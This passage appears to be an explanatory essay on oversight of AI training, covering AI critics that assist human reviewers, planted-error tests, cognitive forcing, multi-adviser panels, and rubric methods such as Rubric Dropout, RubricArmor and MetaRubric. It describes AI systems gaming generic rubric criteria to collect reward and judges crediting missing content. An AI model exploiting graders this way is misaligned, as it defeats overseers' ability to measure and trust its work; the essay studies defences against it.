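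Experts in each domain could collect sound answers and plant one serious error in half of them, using the same types of error in both domains, such as a missing question or a wrong figure. The developer would randomly assign the reviewers in each domain to no critic, critic A or critic B. Each critic has to serve both domains because, if doctors used only A and engineers only B, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the critic or the subject. The table shows invented results.

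| Help | Doctors miss a missing question | Engineers miss a missing question | Doctors miss a wrong figure | Engineers miss a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Critic A | 45% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Critic B | 10% | 10% | 40% | 35% |

Both critics lower the average miss rate from 30% to about 24%. But with critic A, reviewers in both domains fail to notice missing questions more often than they would alone. If such an error occurs in each domain, a doctor and an engineer who both use A will both miss theirs 18% of the time, compared with 4.5% if the engineer uses B instead.

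This pattern would be good evidence of a common cause, because reviewers using critic A miss the same type of error in both domains, and those misses disappear when they use critic B. If misses rose with both critics, the critics might share a weakness. If misses were just as frequent without a critic, the error might be hard for everyone to catch, or the guideline might be at fault. If A's users overlooked missing questions only in medicine, sharing A would not link the two domains for this type of miss.

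The developer should also compare misses item by item within each domain. If two doctors who use the same critic miss the same answers more often than two equally accurate doctors who use different critics, the shared critic is adding joint errors beyond those caused by the difficulty of the answers.

The test takes so much reviewer time that few developers would repeat it for every small update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 45%, the developer needs about 160 judgements in each of the two groups. Filling all 12 cells of the table would take about 1,900 judgements, or 1,600 hours if each took fifty minutes, as CriticGPT's code reviews did. The developer would actually need more than this, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

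Planted errors also include only the kinds that somebody thought of. If nobody on the team thinks of missing questions as an error, the test will not include that kind, and both critics may pass the test.

### A standing sample of unaided reviews

Reviewers who work without a critic or rubric can find errors that nobody thought to plant. Each month, a developer could send them a small random sample of real answers from every domain and compare their verdicts with those of reviewers who had help. This sampling has to be permanent because the critic and the AI system under review keep changing, so last year's comparison may not apply to this year's versions. If every reviewer used the critic, the developer would also have no unaided verdicts for comparison.

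A fault in a shared critic is easier to detect if the domains that use it pool their findings. Suppose unaided reviewers check 200 answers a month in each of five domains. A new fault in the critic leads reviewers who use it to approve serious errors in 3% of answers, and unaided reviewers spot 60% of those errors. They will find three or four cases a month in each domain, which a hospital might dismiss as ordinary disagreement. A team that reads the results from all five domains will see about 18, many of them perhaps of the same type.

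Unaided reviewers also share weaknesses, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, so a sample of unaided reviews will not reveal an error that every reviewer misses. When helped and unaided reviewers disagree, either may be right, and someone with more time has to settle the question. There seems to be no published trial of such a sample for AI critics, so any choice of sample size is a guess.

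### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Developers can also get unaided judgements from the reviewers themselves by asking for a verdict before showing them the critic's comments. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they can accept an AI's recommendation automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations of the AI's recommendation did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The method also helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who like to think hard, more than it helped others.

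Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly with people low in need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking, and a developer can't assume that all its reviewers will enjoy it.

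If the developer keeps each reviewer's original verdict, it can count how often reviewers later give up a correct one. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022), people who expected advice were about as accurate in their initial answers as people who never received any, which suggests that original verdicts can stand in for unaided review. But the participants were making quick judgements about short descriptions or photographs. A programmer facing an hour's work might put little effort into a verdict they can revise later, and doing the review properly twice could nearly double the time it takes.

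Jain and colleagues showed reviewers evidence without a verdict. This approach requires less of reviewers, but it leaves no record of what they would have decided alone.

### Showing advice from several AI systems

When several AI systems advise a reviewer, one may catch what another misses. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdwork site. Each participant judged 50 cases in one of three tasks, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their partner again. For each case, participants answered, read the advice and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

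With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not clearly change on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task.

The next table shows what people with three advisers did when they disagreed with the panel's majority.

| Task | Wrong person switched to right advice: panel unanimous | Wrong person switched to right advice: panel split | Right person resisted wrong advice: panel unanimous | Right person resisted wrong advice: panel split |
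|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A dissenting adviser helped people keep correct answers, but it also made them reject more good advice. With five advisers, people became more accurate after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, which some found confusing. Although everyone had committed to an answer before seeing any advice, most people still gave up correct answers when three advisers agreed on a wrong one.

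The advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote all their explanations. Critics from different companies might differ more. But Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can copy an AI system to create an "artificial majority". Three copies of one critic would tend to agree even where the critic is wrong, and reviewers would find it harder to object.

### Why two brands are not two independent critics

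Critics from different developers can still produce a weaker form of this false majority, because their models often make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two critics misses 20% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of serious errors get past both, so the second critic catches four-fifths of what the first one misses. If their excess joint error, the amount above that 4%, is 8 percentage points, 12% get past both and the second critic catches only two-fifths of what the first one misses.

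Reviewers may not account for the critics' tendency to miss the same errors. If one answer in ten contains a serious error and the critics never object to sound answers, an answer that passes both critics has a 1.3% chance of containing a serious error. A reviewer who assumed the critics missed errors independently would estimate the chance at 0.4%.

A developer should therefore choose a second critic by how many of the first critic's misses it catches. For example, the first critic might miss 20% of errors. Critic X catches 85% of all errors but only 30% of those misses, while critic Y catches 70% of all errors and 60% of those misses. Adding X would leave 14% of errors undetected and adding Y only 8%, so Y is the better addition even though it is less accurate overall. A developer can get these figures from the planted-error test, but not from a critic's brand name.

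### Critics that make different mistakes from people

The ideal critic would be strong where people are weak, even if it sometimes failed on easy cases. But people may not listen to such a critic. A 2022 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested this with 901 participants, 305 of whom worked without help to show which cases people find hard. They judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or how a speed date had gone.

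The researchers then created artificial advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Some erred only on the cases people found hardest, some only on the cases people found easiest, and some at random. Each of the other 596 participants worked with one of these advisers.

| | Adviser with human-like errors | Adviser with opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser disagreed with the person's initial answer | 26% of judgements | 57% of judgements |
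| Person switched when the adviser disagreed | 43% of the time | 26% of the time |
| Person switched, out of all judgements | 11% | 15% |

Participants were much less likely to follow objections from the adviser that could correct more of their mistakes. This adviser still changed more answers, because it disagreed with people more often. It also raised accuracy slightly more, though that difference was only borderline significant. But it fell further short of its potential. People were less willing to take its advice, good or bad, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

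Even after feedback on 25 practice cases, they also thought the adviser with human-like errors was about 6 percentage points more accurate, although it wasn't. A developer that lets reviewers choose the critic they find most useful may therefore end up with one that shares their blind spots.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem because its advisers made mistakes that would look absurd to most people and gave predictions without anything the person could check. A programmer who doubts a critic can at least look at the line of code it flagged.

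### Dropping criteria at random

Developers can also change the rubric. The research on this has again used automated graders.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and recur across requests. An AI system can learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and collect points for it everywhere. To make such tricks less profitable, their software removes a random selection of criteria from each rubric at every training step, usually 30% to 50% of them. The score becomes

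R = Σₖ mₖwₖsₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

where wₖ and sₖ are the weight and score of criterion k, as before, and mₖ is 1 if the software keeps the criterion for that step and 0 if it doesn't. All answers to the same request face the same reduced rubric, because otherwise the software would be comparing scores from different tests.

Random removal favours no criterion on average, but it makes a lead based on one criterion much less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If the software drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.2. The AI system should therefore learn single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an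 intuition, not an established explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded models trained on medical and science rubrics, using separate tests. For the largest model, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. The best scores during training were similar with and without it, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same trick and the software independently drops each one 50% of the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results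 further.

No amount of dropout can fill a gap in a rubric.

### Attacking and revising the rubric

*Rubric Armor*, by Yang and colleagues (a different team, despite the shared name), describes RubricArmor, a method that can add a missing criterion to a rubric. An AI agent writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric but has a serious defect. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a judge confirms the defect. Another agent then revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For the sore knee, the first agent might recommend ibuprofen without asking about other medicines, and the revised rubric would then require asking about them.

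Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt, and they were hardly any longer. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the agent only described possible defects instead of writing an actual flawed answer. The benefit also depended on the model. On the JudgeBench tests, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by less than one point with GLM-5.1, which was already much more accurate.

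Each rubric requires many model calls, and an error by the judge can introduce faults into the rubric. The same model writes the attacks, judges the defects and makes the repairs. If none of its attacks involve blood thinners, the gap may remain after all seven rounds, both in this rubric and in every other one the model repairs. A doctor could write some of the attacks, though nobody has measured how much that would help.

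In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) revise the rubric while the AI system is training. To measure how often judges give credit for missing content, they first had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion, deleting the content that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. A developer could run the same test in every domain that uses a shared verifier.

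In one example, a criterion required the AI system to ask where a patient lived, but the judge gave credit to an answer that only noted that guidelines differ between regions. MetaRubric can replace a loose criterion such as "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". It accepts new wording only if the wording preserves the original requirement and brings the judge's assessments closer to a reference panel's on separate answers. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the AI system fails most often, and limits the credit for each criterion according to how much of the required content is present and supported.

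On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, this raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary training with a fixed judge, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points over the best alternative training algorithm. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, and all of their benchmarks were medical. A new model trained with only the finished rubric achieved 5% of the full gain on one test and 21% on another, so much of the benefit seems to come from revising the rubric as the model's errors change.

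### The cost of varying guidelines

A developer could also give reviewers different guidelines so that they don't all overlook the same thing, but then their scores would no longer be comparable. For example, one hospital's guideline might deduct 5 points if an answer doesn't ask about other medicines, while another's deducts 2. If both deduct 3 points for leaving out the daily limit, they would rank the two omissions in opposite order.

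| Answer | Score at the first hospital | Score at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit but doesn't ask about other medicines | 5 | 8 |
| Asks about other medicines but leaves out the limit | 7 | 7 |

The hospitals rank the two answers in opposite orders, so combining their scores would give a reward model contradictory training data. If both hospitals scored some of the same answers, the developer could see the conflict but couldn't resolve it by adding a fixed number of points to one hospital's scores.

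The developer would do less damage by keeping the rules the same and varying the examples, as Parmar and colleagues recommend. It could also ask every reviewer what else is wrong with the answer and keep the reply separate from the score. A doctor who thought of blood thinners could then report the problem even if the guideline had no deduction for it.

### What to share and what to vary

The recommendations in the table apply this evidence to human review. Most are partly inference, because no experiment has compared shared and varied tools across several domains.

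| Tool | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the guideline | Share among people whose scores the developer will compare | Experiments show that detailed rules increase agreement, but not that they increase accuracy |
| Examples in the guideline | Vary between reviewers | Examples narrowed what people wrote in an experiment; the effect on reviewing is inference |
| Initial verdicts | Collect separately, before any advice | Experiments disagree about whether this reduces over-reliance; using the verdicts to detect shared faults is inference |
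| Critics for the same answer | Vary, if the second critic catches what the first one misses | Three advisers helped in two of three tasks; the rule for choosing them is inference |
| Critics across domains | Share a clearly better critic, but test it in each domain | Inference |
| Rubric criteria | Share known requirements, but have different people and models look for gaps | Experiments with automated graders support attacking rubrics; varying who does it is inference |
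| Error types, audit findings and repairs | Share | Inference |
| Dates of critic updates | Vary between domains | Inference |

If one critic is clearly better than the others, engineers who used different critics across domains would routinely miss more errors in order to guard against a joint failure that might never happen.

Staggering the updates costs less. In the earlier example of the faulty March update, if doctors had kept the old critic until May, the developer could have traced April's deleted accounts to the new version and withdrawn it before any doctor used it. But doctors would also wait two months for every improvement, and the delay would protect them only from faults that show up in code within that time. An urgent repair to a fault that already affects every domain should go out everywhere at once.
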